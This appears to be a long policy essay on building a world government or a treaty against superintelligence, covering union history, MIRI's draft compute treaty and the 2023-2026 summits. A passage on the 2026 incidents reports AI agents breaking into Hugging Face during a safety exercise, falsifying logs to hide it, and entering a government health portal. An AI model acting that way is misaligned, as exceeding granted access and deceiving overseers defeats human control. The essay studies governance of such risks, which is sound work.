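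It is also uncertain which of the two dangers would come first. If AI progress stalls or governments hold it back, a severe climate disaster might come first and leave governments with less money and attention for controlling AI. If AGI comes early, it might help engineers develop cleaner technology, or it might speed up economic growth and raise emissions. An authority over AI would have to start work within a few years to be ready for the earliest projected dates for AGI, while one that managed the retreat of the ice sheets would have to last for centuries.

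## How long political unions take to build

The history of three smaller or weaker unions helps in judging whether people could build a world government in the roughly four years left before the end of 2030. Europeans have been building the European Union (EU) for more than seventy years, and it still has no army. The United States took thirteen years to set up its present government. The United Nations (UN) took only fourteen months, but the great powers gave up almost none of their independence to create it.

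### The European Union

In May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed that France and West Germany put their coal and steel industries under a common authority, so that neither could secretly arm against the other. Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg joined them. The six countries signed a treaty in April 1951, and the authority opened in August 1952, a little over two years after Schuman's proposal. Later treaties added more powers.

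| Took effect | Treaty | What members began to share |
|---|---|---|
| 1952 | Paris (signed 1951) | Control of coal and steel |
| 1958 | Rome (1957) | Tariffs, foreign trade, farming, competition rules and civil nuclear energy |
| 1987 | Single European Act (1986) | Most rules for a single market, by majority vote |
| 1993 | Maastricht (1992) | A plan for a single currency, which began in 1999 |
| 1999 | Amsterdam (1997) | Borders, asylum and immigration, at first mostly by unanimous vote |
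| 2003 | Nice (2001) | Majority voting on some further subjects, before ten more countries joined |
| 2009 | Lisbon (2007) | Majority voting on most police and criminal justice matters |

The process was even slower than these dates suggest. The Treaty of Rome provided for majority votes on many subjects from 1966. President Charles de Gaulle of France resisted by keeping his ministers away from meetings for about seven months, and afterwards governments usually kept negotiating until everyone agreed. Majority voting became normal only after the Single European Act, about twenty years later than the treaty had planned.

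The members made the least progress on defence. In May 1952 the six founding members signed a treaty to create a European army. Four parliaments approved it, but the French National Assembly rejected it in August 1954, and every member still commands its own forces.

Voters can also stop a union from growing. Leaders signed a European constitution in October 2004, and the following spring 55% of French voters and 62% of Dutch voters rejected it. Governments then moved most of its contents into the Lisbon Treaty, which Irish voters turned down in 2008 and accepted in 2009. The treaty took effect nearly eight years after the constitution's drafters first met. The process took almost twice the time left before the end of 2030, even though the countries involved were democracies and most already belonged to the union they were revising.

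In 2026 any EU member can still veto a common foreign policy, a tax law, the entry of a new country or a change to the treaties. The Union's budget is only about 1% of its members' combined income. Wendt (2015) pointed out in *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary* that members have been least willing to hand over control of their armed forces and national security. A world government would need that control to stop a state from building a forbidden weapon, so Czarnecki's plan to convert the EU would begin without the most important power.

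The founders also had advantages that a world federation could not expect. They were six neighbouring democracies that had just lived through a destructive war. The United States gave them money to rebuild and protected them from the Soviet Union, so they could merge their markets without first agreeing on a common army. No outside power could protect the members of a world federation while they learned to trust one another.

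### The United States

The thirteen American colonies declared independence in July 1776. Their first constitution, the Articles of Confederation, took effect in 1781. It allowed Congress to declare war but not to levy taxes, and every state had to agree to any amendment. In 1782 Rhode Island blocked a 5% import duty that Congress needed to pay its war debts.

Delegates met in Philadelphia in May 1787 to revise the Articles of Confederation and wrote a new constitution instead. They avoided the requirement for unanimous approval by declaring that the constitution would take effect among the states that ratified it once nine had done so. The new Congress met in March 1789, less than two years after the convention opened. Rhode Island did not join until May 1790, after the Senate had passed a bill to cut off its trade.

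The US federal government showed in 1794 that it could enforce its laws, when George Washington led almost 13,000 militiamen against a tax revolt in Pennsylvania. The dispute over whether a state could leave the union lasted until 1865, when the North won a civil war that killed at least 620,000 soldiers.

Determined American states replaced a weak union with a strong one in under two years, which is encouraging for federalists. But the convention built on a Congress that had existed for over a decade. The states had about four million people and had just won a war together, and most of their leaders shared a language and a legal tradition. Britain and Spain still held territory on their borders, which gave them a good reason to stay united. A world government would have no foreign enemy. It also could not pressure China, Russia or the United States into joining by threatening a trade ban,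 as the Americans did with Rhode Island, because each of them could survive the ban and threaten a nuclear war.

### The United Nations and its veto

American, British, Soviet and Chinese officials outlined the UN at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington between August and October 1944. Franklin Roosevelt, Winston Churchill and Joseph Stalin settled the voting rules at Yalta the following February. Fifty governments negotiated the final text in San Francisco from April to June 1945, and the Charter took effect on 24 October.

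The founders could work this quickly because they were allies about to win a world war, and their defeated enemies had no say. American planners had also started years earlier. But the founders were quick mainly because the great powers did not have to submit to the new body. The Security Council can order economic sanctions and military action, which bind every member. Today such a decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) can veto it. When many smaller countries objected to the veto in San Francisco, the American senator Tom Connally tore up a copy of the Charter in front of them to show what they would be doing if they insisted.

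The UN Charter called for members to sign agreements placing troops at the Security Council's disposal. The permanent members could not agree on the size and make-up of the forces, and no country has ever signed such an agreement. If an institution is finished only when it can enforce its decisions against powerful states, the UN is still unfinished after 81 years.

Turning the United Nations into a world government would mean changing its Charter. Under Article 108, two thirds of the General Assembly must vote for an amendment, and two thirds of the members, currently 129 of 193, must then ratify it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. The US Senate or the Chinese government could therefore block an amendment by refusing to ratify it. Article 109 lets members call a general conference to review the Charter, but its proposals need the same ratifications. The founders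 expected members to consider such a conference within ten years. The General Assembly approved the idea in principle in 1955, but governments have never held one.

Great powers sometimes accept reforms they did not vote for. In 1963 the General Assembly voted to enlarge the Security Council from eleven to fifteen seats. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained, but all four ratified the change within two years. They gave up little, because they kept their vetoes. Governments have discussed another enlargement since 1993 without agreeing on one.

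States that wanted a world government could bypass the UN Charter and found a new organisation, as the Americans bypassed the Articles of Confederation. They would need nobody's permission, but a permanent member of the Security Council that refused to join would be no more constrained than before.

### Is a world state inevitable?

Some scholars expect the great powers to accept a world state eventually. Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State is Inevitable*, argued that the system of separate states will develop into a world state much as an embryo develops into an adult, unless something kills it first. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) described Wendt as perhaps America's most influential theorist of international relations.

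Two pressures drive the process in his theory. States that fear one another compete to develop better weapons, so war becomes ever more destructive. People and nations also want recognition, meaning that others accept them as equals with rights, and they will sometimes die for it. A conqueror can force the conquered to obey, but they will keep struggling. Their submission also gives him little satisfaction, because he does not respect the people who are honouring him. Wendt took this last idea from the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel. Only mutual recognition is stable, and each stage of world politics provides more of it:

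1. **A system of states.** States treat each other as enemies without rights. They fight until one conquers the other or both are exhausted.
2. **A society of states.** States accept each other's right to exist but still fight limited wars. The wars grow costlier, and people become less willing to die in them.
3. **A world society.** States settle disputes peacefully and respect foreigners' rights, but nobody has to help the victim if one state turns aggressive.
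4. **Collective security.** All states defend any state that comes under attack. A state can still withdraw, rearm and decide for itself whom to kill.
5. **A world state.** A common authority enforces everyone's rights, and states can no longer withdraw.

Wendt conceded that dangerous weapons alone would not bring about the last step to a world government. Nuclear deterrence made war so dangerous during the Cold War that both sides preferred an armed stand-off to a common government. Even if everyone would be safer under such a government, nobody wants to disarm first. He therefore thought people would have to come to identify with humanity as a whole, as members of a nation identify with one another.

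He called the great powers the greatest obstacle and expected small states and armed groups, such as North Korea and al-Qaeda, to wear down their resistance as destructive weapons spread. That route is alarming for anyone who wants a world government to prevent existential catastrophe, because it depends on more states and groups acquiring deadly weapons.

In *Why a World State is Inevitable*, Wendt guessed that a world state would emerge within 100 to 200 years, or between about 2103 and 2203. He put a question mark after the range and added that nothing in the argument depended on it. Another version of the article, with the same title, gives "within 100 years".

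The theory has drawn objections from within Wendt's own school of thought, constructivism, which holds that ideas and identities shape how states behave. In *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, Shannon and Wendt (2005) debated whether the theory leaves room for human choice. Vaughn Shannon argued that a world state is not inevitable because people have agency. Wendt's original article had allowed that people's choices affect the route to a world state and the speed of getting there. But if states can choose at every stage, it is hard to see why they could not keep choosing to remain separate.

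The theory is also difficult to test, because Wendt counts both mergers and break-ups of political units as support, so only the final outcome could refute it. In his 2015 talk he cited an estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political units 5,000 years ago, and it has fewer than 200 now. At a steady rate of decline, the number would have halved about every 430 years, and it would take another 3,300 years to get from 200 to one. Since 1945 the number of states has risen as colonies became independent. Wendt counted this as support too, because he thought peoples need recognition as nations before they will join something larger.

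He also pointed to the EU's growing unity and to governments increasingly asking the UN to authorise wars. Both trends look weaker in 2026, after the United Kingdom left the EU, Russia invaded Ukraine, and the United States and Israel attacked Iran.

In one of the article's notes, Wendt acknowledged that an asteroid, a plague or an ecological collapse could prevent a world state from forming, just as an organism may die before it matures. His theory therefore cannot reassure anyone who fears such a catastrophe in the next century.

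### Centuries rather than years

Karim Jebari and Julia Adler defend a looser prediction in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (2025), a paper for the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm. They expect a set of global institutions that makes war between states much less likely, settles disputes with an authority that states accept, and makes cooperation much easier. A world state would qualify, but so would a closely connected union of sovereign states. They argue that such a system would greatly reduce the risk of extinction, mainly by ending arms races and wars between great powers.

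They find support for the prediction in the three main schools of international relations:

- **Realism** holds that states seek security because no higher authority protects them. Nuclear weapons leave even the strongest state open to destruction. Daniel Deudney concludes that states need a system of mutual restraint, in which several separate authorities must agree before anyone can use the most destructive weapons.
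- **Liberalism** emphasises trade, international institutions and democracy. Trade makes war more expensive, institutions make agreements easier to reach and monitor, and democracies rarely fight each other. The three reinforce one another until war is practically impossible.
- **Constructivism** supplies Wendt's argument about recognition.

Only some members of each of the three rival schools make the prediction, which makes their agreement less impressive. John Mearsheimer, a leading realist, thinks that institutions merely serve powerful states and that oceans prevent any country from dominating the world. Jebari and Adler answer that drones, satellites and cyberattacks have made the oceans less of a barrier, but they leave others to answer his point about institutions, which is more damaging for a union formed by consent. The liberal argument has also weakened, since Freedom House, an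 American research group, found that freedom declined worldwide every year from 2006 to 2024.

Jebari and Adler give no date for a world government, and they note that of the scholars they draw on, only Wendt does. They say nobody can be certain whether it will take centuries or millennia, but they lean towards centuries because international institutions have multiplied and trade grew from about 25% of world output in 1972 to 63% in 2022. But trade had already reached about 61% in 2008, so the trend they extend almost stopped after that.

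Waiting centuries would be dangerous on their own assumptions. They cite Toby Ord's estimate that the chance of an existential catastrophe this century is one in six. If the risk stayed the same in every century, the chance of a catastrophe would be 31% within 200 years and 84% within 1,000 years.

In a 2022 book, the historian Michael Bess proposes strengthening the UN step by step until it becomes a democratic world federation, with 2150 as a speculative completion date. The federation would control military security, climate policy and dangerous technologies, while national governments would still handle most everyday matters. His steps include weighting UN votes by countries' size and power, making the Security Council more representative, and creating a common force that could deal with states that cheat.

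Bess's strongest point is that even partial cooperation helps. A group of countries can cut emissions or tighten the rules for biological laboratories without waiting for a world constitution. He compares such changes to compound interest and takes encouragement from the EU, whose founding countries had been at war with each other only a few years before.

Bess's schedule suits climate change better than AI. He expected AI to cause little harm worse than job losses over the following decade or two, and thought it would become much harder to control in three to five decades. Some of the forecasters in the previous section now expect that stage before 2030. If they are right, the temporary measures in his plan would have to govern AI for more than a century before the federation was formed.

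### Would people support it?

The evidence that voters would never accept a world government, as politicians often assume, is weaker than they might think. *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?* (Ghassim and Pauli, 2024) reports surveys of more than 42,000 people in 17 countries between 2017 and 2021. The countries include China, India, Russia and the United States, and together have 54% of the world's population.

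The researchers randomly divided respondents into groups and asked each about a different kind of world government. Some read only the words "world government". Others read that it would be democratic, with elections or other ways for citizens to take part, or that it would deal only with global issues and leave the rest to national governments. Respondents answered on a six-point scale without a neutral option.

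| World government described as | Support, counting countries equally | Support, weighting by population |
|---|---|---|
| No details | 48% | 58% |
| Democratic | 67% | 71% |
| Dealing with climate change, poverty and peace | 66% | 69% |
| Dealing with COVID-19 | 64% | 69% |
| Democratic, and dealing with climate change, poverty and peace | 69% | 72% |
| Democratic, and dealing with COVID-19 | 72% | 74% |

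Because respondents were randomly assigned a description, the details themselves must have raised support. Support was generally higher in countries with more people, less freedom, less power or lower incomes. The United States was the exception. No description won a majority there, and nearly a third of the American respondents gave no answer. According to Oxford's politics department, support was high in the other four permanent members of the Security Council. But the American veto alone could block a new Charter, and Chinese and Russian citizens cannot vote out leaders who disagree with them.

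The support may also be shallow. The 69% who favoured a democratic government for global issues include 28% of respondents who only "somewhat" supported it. The description did not mention new taxes, or what would happen when the rest of the world outvoted the respondent's own country. Support for an idea may not carry over to a specific proposal. About 70% of French people told the EU's pollsters in late 2004 that they favoured having a European constitution, but most voters rejected the actual text six months later. Ghassim's *Perceptions of a Global Democratic Deficit*, which used another survey of about 42,000 people in 17 countries, found that most people do not consider global governance highly undemocratic. They may like the idea of a world government without feeling much need to demand one.

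### Can a shock speed it up?

Federalists can reply that the usual timelines do not apply in an emergency. Ghassim and Pauli list several institutions that governments founded after disasters, and Wendt thought a regional nuclear war might leave memories painful enough to unite the world. But great powers have rarely agreed to obey a common authority, even after enormous shocks.

| Shock | What governments built | Could it compel a great power? |
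|---|---|---|
| First World War | League of Nations, 1920 | No. Major decisions needed unanimity, and the United States never joined. |
| Second World War | United Nations, 1945 | No. Each permanent member has a veto. |
| Second World War | European Coal and Steel Community, 1952 | Partly. It could fine French and German companies. |
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | A direct teleprinter link for written messages between Washington and Moscow, and a partial ban on nuclear tests, 1963 | No. |
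| Yugoslav wars and Rwandan genocide | International Criminal Court, 2002 | No. The United States, Russia and China stayed out. |
| COVID-19 pandemic | WHO Pandemic Agreement, adopted in 2025 | No. It gives the World Health Organization no power over national policy. |

In a crisis, a frightened government may look after its own people first. The influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920 killed perhaps 50 million people and produced no strong health authority. The Great Depression of the 1930s led countries to cooperate less and raise tariffs against one another. Jebari and Adler note that governments hoarded protective equipment and tests during the COVID-19 pandemic, and that some spread false claims about foreign vaccines.

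Shocks have brought countries closer together more readily when they already belonged to a union. In June 2012, during the euro crisis, leaders of the countries using the euro agreed to put their largest banks under a common supervisor, which started work in November 2014. In July 2020, a few months into the pandemic, EU leaders agreed to borrow €750 billion together. The EU already had a shared treasury of sorts, a central bank, a court and decades of practice in bargaining, which is much more than the world as a whole has to build on.

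Fear also fades, sometimes before parliaments vote. France proposed the European army in October 1950, four months after North Korea invaded the South and made a Soviet attack on Europe seem more likely. By the time the French National Assembly rejected the plan, Stalin was dead and the fighting in Korea had stopped. Advocates can save time by having a draft ready, as the American planners of the UN did. If a great shock came in 2028 and governments then worked as fast as they did in 1944 and 1945, they could have a charter in force by 2030. They would still have to persuade the great powers to give up their vetoes, which those powers insisted on even after some 70 million people had died in the Second World War.

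A shock can only help if people survive it with enough time and freedom to act. Climate change will probably cause many such shocks, but people may see a flood or a famine as a local disaster rather than a reason to unite the world. An engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI might do irreparable harm the first time. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that a severe but survivable disaster would come before half of all catastrophes, and that governments would respond to a third of those disasters by building an effective authority in time. Waiting for a shock would then prevent only one catastrophe in six.

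## A treaty against superintelligence, and the talks of 2023 to 2026

A treaty limited to AI would require much less of states than a world government. They could keep their armies, taxes and borders, and give up only the freedom to build superintelligence. One of the most detailed designs comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has warned about superintelligence since the 2000s. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. The halt could last for decades, until researchers know how to control a superintelligence.

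Scher and colleagues think the halt has to cover every country. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

### Limits on training

Training an AI model takes an enormous number of simple calculations, called floating-point operations. The draft uses their total number as a measure of how dangerous a model might be.

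| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No permission needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The developer reports its code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve |
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| More than 10²³ of further training on a model that existed before the treaty | Prohibited |

The upper limit is below what companies had already reached. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about three times as many operations as the limit allows, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 existing models exceeded it. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train a new one as large. Scher and colleagues compare this to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap warships they already had.

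They would rather limit what a model can do than how much computation went into it. But nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and a limit that applied only after training might come too late. They therefore chose a computation limit they consider safe with the methods of 2025, and left room to change it.

### Registering the chips

Inspectors can enforce these limits only if they know where the computing power is. The draft measures it in units of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of the early 2020s. Any cluster with more power than 16 of these chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility open to inspectors. At a realistic speed, 16 chips take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Hobbyists could therefore own small clusters, but breaking the main limit with one would take too long to be practical.

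Each member would have 120 days to find all its larger clusters, bring them into declared facilities and hand over a register of the chips' locations and serial numbers. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified that it had been destroyed. Companies could keep their data centres, and the owners of smaller clusters could use their chips remotely.

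Inspectors would track new chips from the factory. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only ASML makes the machines needed to print them. Chips would therefore be a scarce ingredient that a world authority can count, like uranium in the American plan of 1946. However, China is developing its own supply chain.

Inspectors would have to tell whether the chips in a data centre were running an old model, which the treaty allows, or training a new one. They could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the operator's declared work to check that the results match. If they still could not tell, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Monitoring might in future be built into the chips, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that mechanisms able to withstand tampering by a state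 would take two to five years to develop.

### Limits on research

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by two thirds every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone with 16 chips could train it in a week without telling the inspectors. A single discovery can also bring large savings at once. The transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven, which is roughly two years' worth of savings at the estimated rate.

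The draft therefore bans research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and they hope to keep the ban narrow, with exceptions for specialised systems such as self-driving cars. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, so governments could interview them and protect those who report violations. Inspectors would also check that every training run above 10²² operations used only methods from an approved list, because an unfamiliar method would suggest secret research.

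A research ban is much harder to verify than a register of chips, because a small group can develop an idea on paper. The American consultants of 1946 also put research on explosives under their proposed authority. But a physicist with a new bomb design still needed uranium, whereas an AI researcher with a good enough idea might not need many chips.

### Countries that refuse to join

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to non-members. They would approve most chip sales to one another, which would give governments a reason to join. A non-member could still rent computing power in a member country, under inspection. If it tried to build a superintelligence anyway, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project in other ways. The draft's summary of these measures does not mention bombing, but a note compares a single superintelligence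 built by a non-member to a mass thermonuclear exchange and says members must treat it accordingly.

This goes well beyond the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which does not authorise its members to stop a country that never signed it. Scher and colleagues expect force would rarely be necessary, because the United States and China together could persuade or pressure nearly everyone else. Taiwan would need a special arrangement, since most governments do not recognise it as a state. Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections through an agreement with the United States and the IAEA.

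### Would this be a world government for AI?

The treaty would create an Executive Council, with only the United States and China as members at first, and a technical body to run the inspections. The Council would decide by consensus, and any member could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could tighten limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

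| Power | Who would hold it | World government in this field? |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the training limits | The technical body, subject to an American or Chinese veto | For every country except those two |
| Approving medium-sized training runs | American and Chinese inspectors, either of whom can refuse | Very nearly, since even the United States would need China's consent at home |
| Registering chips and approving their transfer | The technical body | Partly, because national police would still do most of the searching |
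| Banning research | Each state, through its own laws | No |
| Stopping non-members | The members, using their own agencies and forces | In practice yes for weak countries, though without a world police force |

The treaty would be a strong supranational authority over most countries, but for the United States and China it would be an agreement between equals, since no third party could overrule them. Together the two would resemble Bostrom's singleton, but only for AI and only while they agreed. The Council would also approve challenge inspections, which a country requests when it suspects another of cheating. If that decision needs consensus like the others, the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. Each would then have to rely on its own spies and satellites, which both would keep using according to the draft.

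Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposed a much higher limit of 10²⁷ operations in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He would also cap the speed at which a system may run and make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent. His plan depends less on a new world body because national governments could begin on their own.

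*A Narrow Path*, published in 2024 by the London campaign group ControlAI, proposes to prevent superintelligence for 20 years and to ban AI systems that improve other AI systems or can escape from their operators. Its treaty would create an international commission, a court and a joint research laboratory. The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, named after the American proposal of 1946, comes closest to world federalism. Following the model of the American convention of 1787, it wants states to negotiate a treaty by weighted majority, so that one government could not block the rest. But the United States and China would have to agree to a process in which other countries could outvote them.

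### Hidden chips and sudden withdrawals

Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips, and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Under the draft's assumptions about speed, a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in about twelve days.

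A secret project could therefore break the limit easily, but the limit is deliberately low. The same cluster would need more than three years to perform 10²⁶ operations, a number that training runs for the largest models had passed by 2025. During that time, a worker might reveal the project or an inspector might notice its electricity use. Better training methods would shorten the project, so the research ban and the chip register depend on each other.

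A government might also break the treaty openly. If it expelled the inspectors from a single site with 100,000 chips, it could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days, assuming the chips ran as efficiently as in a small cluster. By comparison, Baruch thought in 1946 that a government might have a bomb within twelve months of seizing an atomic plant. A training run of that size would not necessarily produce a superintelligence, but the other members would have very little time to respond.

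Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger. Destroying all AI chips and the factories that make them would give the other members a decade or more of warning, but people could no longer use existing AI. As a compromise, their proposal would keep the chips but concentrate them in known places so that members could disable them, and would let the Council cap yearly production. Members would also be more reluctant to sell one another chipmaking machines than chips, because a country might join, build factories and then withdraw.

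The design has become less adequate since November 2025, when Scher and colleagues thought it would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it at once. They wanted to stop AI development before any system could automate AI research. They warned that if such a system already existed, inspectors would have to control how people use it as well as how they train new models. METR's report on Anthropic suggests that AI was already contributing a great deal to AI research by October 2026. A treaty adopted in 2028 might therefore need inspectors to monitor what ordinary users ask existing models to do, which would be far more intrusive than counting chips.

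### Distrust, lost benefits and abuse

The United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips. Scher and colleagues argue for compulsory registration because voluntary declarations would convince neither side. Each country would send its own inspectors instead of trusting an international official. The inspectors would not be allowed to remove data from a site, and sensitive facilities could rely more on instruments and less on foreign visitors. Still, each government would be letting its main rival examine its own companies' training code. Scher and colleagues admit in their draft that secrets could leak and that the United States would give up its lead in AI.

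A long halt would lead to deaths if better AI would have produced better medicine. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a 20-year halt delayed advances that would have saved 5 million lives a year, or 100 million in all. Counting only people alive today, the halt would still save more lives on average than it lost if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than about 1.2 percentage points. Scher and colleagues cite estimates of around 10% for the risk from AI, which would easily justify a halt that works. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% would conclude that a halt is not justified, unless they also count future generations. The draft would reduce deaths from delayed medicine by allowing exceptions for medical systems and leaving existing models in use.

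Governments could also abuse the power to monitor data centres and researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is more dangerous, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave control of it to between one and ten people. This is a good answer to anyone who expects developers to make superintelligence obey. But Scher and colleagues think developers are not on course to do so, and the answer is less persuasive if nobody would control the superintelligence. Their main defence of the added surveillance therefore has to be the risk of extinction.

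In 2025 they wrote that governments lacked the political will for such a treaty. They proposed starting with openness and confidence-building measures, and adding the limits later. Governments had begun something like this early stage in 2023.

### Three years of summits

In November 2023 the British government hosted other governments and AI companies at Bletchley Park. China attended, although some British politicians had objected to inviting it. The meeting was the first in a series of summits, and other bodies drew up separate agreements over the same period.

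| Date | Result | What it binds anyone to do |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023, Bletchley | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China, warn that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Nothing |
| May 2024, Seoul | 16 companies promise to publish safety policies, and not to develop or deploy models whose risks they cannot keep within limits they set themselves | Nothing in law |
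| September 2024, Council of Europe | A treaty on AI, human rights and democracy opens for signature | Countries that ratify it have legal duties, but it exempts national security |
| February 2025, Paris | About 60 countries sign a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refuse | Nothing |
| August 2025, United Nations | The General Assembly creates a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI | Nothing. The panel assesses evidence but does not prescribe policy |
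| February 2026, New Delhi | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorse a declaration on spreading the benefits of AI | Nothing |

The summits dealt less with catastrophe as AI became more capable, but they still had some practical effect. Britain, the United States and several other countries set up government institutes to test advanced models, and the Bletchley meeting led to a regular international report on AI safety, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. A future inspectorate would need testers like those at the institutes, though none of the institutes can order a company to stop.

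The UN's panel has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The dialogue brings governments together each year, first in Geneva and then in New York. Neither the panel nor the dialogue may deal with military AI. Together they resemble the early IPCC, whose first report came out in 1990, twenty-five years before the Paris Agreement.

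The EU has gone further on its own territory. Under the AI Act, a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and offers it in the EU must assess and reduce serious risks. The law sets no upper limit on the amount of computation used in training.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. They falsified logs to try to hide what they had done, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The Australian government later reported that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health data portal. People regained control, and no catastrophe followed. Advocates of a treaty saw these incidents as the kind of survivable shock that might bring governments together, so how governments responded is a useful test of that idea.

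Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded on 12 September with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the speed of progress, and cooperation among governments. Amodei committed Anthropic to having such evaluators whatever its rivals did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this, though no one can force either company to keep its promise.

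Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September. The Associated Press reported that they warned of a risk to all of humanity, and *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) described AI executives urging the UN to act. The briefing created no obligations, but the Council has more power to act than any other international body. In 2004, its Resolution 1540 ordered every country to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists. If the five permanent members agreed, the Council could impose limits on AI training in the same way, without waiting for almost 200 governments to ratify a treaty.

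Six days later, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. It covers only American companies, so it gives them no assurance about their Chinese competitors.

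The companies have continued to ask for common rules. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before crossing each limit. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and it argued that common standards would let a careful company pause without falling behind. A few hours before OpenAI's announcement, Amodei had published proposals for legislation on the pace of development, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. Anthropic was also delaying the training of new advanced models by six weeks, and said the delay was unrelated to any incident.

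OpenAI wants to base its limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity reflects a model's ability more closely than the number of operations used to train it. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that different companies' scores are hard to compare, and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. According to InfoCom, outsiders cannot check OpenAI's published scores, because they come from its internal code. MIRI's chip inspectors could at least make their counts without relying on the company. OpenAI has also left open who would enforce its limits.

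### What Washington and Beijing agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments held no regular talks on AI before trying again in 2026.

On 25 September, after a summit at the White House, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which uses Trump's preferred name for all AI. The Chinese government called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which describe talks about risks and benefits and promise the next exchange by, or in, November. The commitment was to talk and to set up the channel, and it did not limit what either country may build.

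The technology analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that the channel would require each country to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. A likely case would be an AI agent that broke into computers in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Even a channel this limited would be useful, because a government under attack from a runaway system might otherwise think its rival had ordered the attack. The channel would resemble the hotline between Washington and Moscow after the Cuban missile crisis, which helped the two sides communicate but did not remove any weapons.

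The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described more ambitious aims on 10 November. He expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said Trump's next meeting with Xi, in Shenzhen, would advance the talks.

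That meeting took place on 19 November and lasted an hour. Afterwards Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). This covers much more than the nuclear promise of 2024, but it is weaker in form, because it does not appear in any written statement from the talks (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). China's official news agency reported only that Xi had spoken of keeping AI under human control. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)). Compliance would be very difficult to check, because a weapon that waits for an officer's approval can look exactly like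 one that does not.

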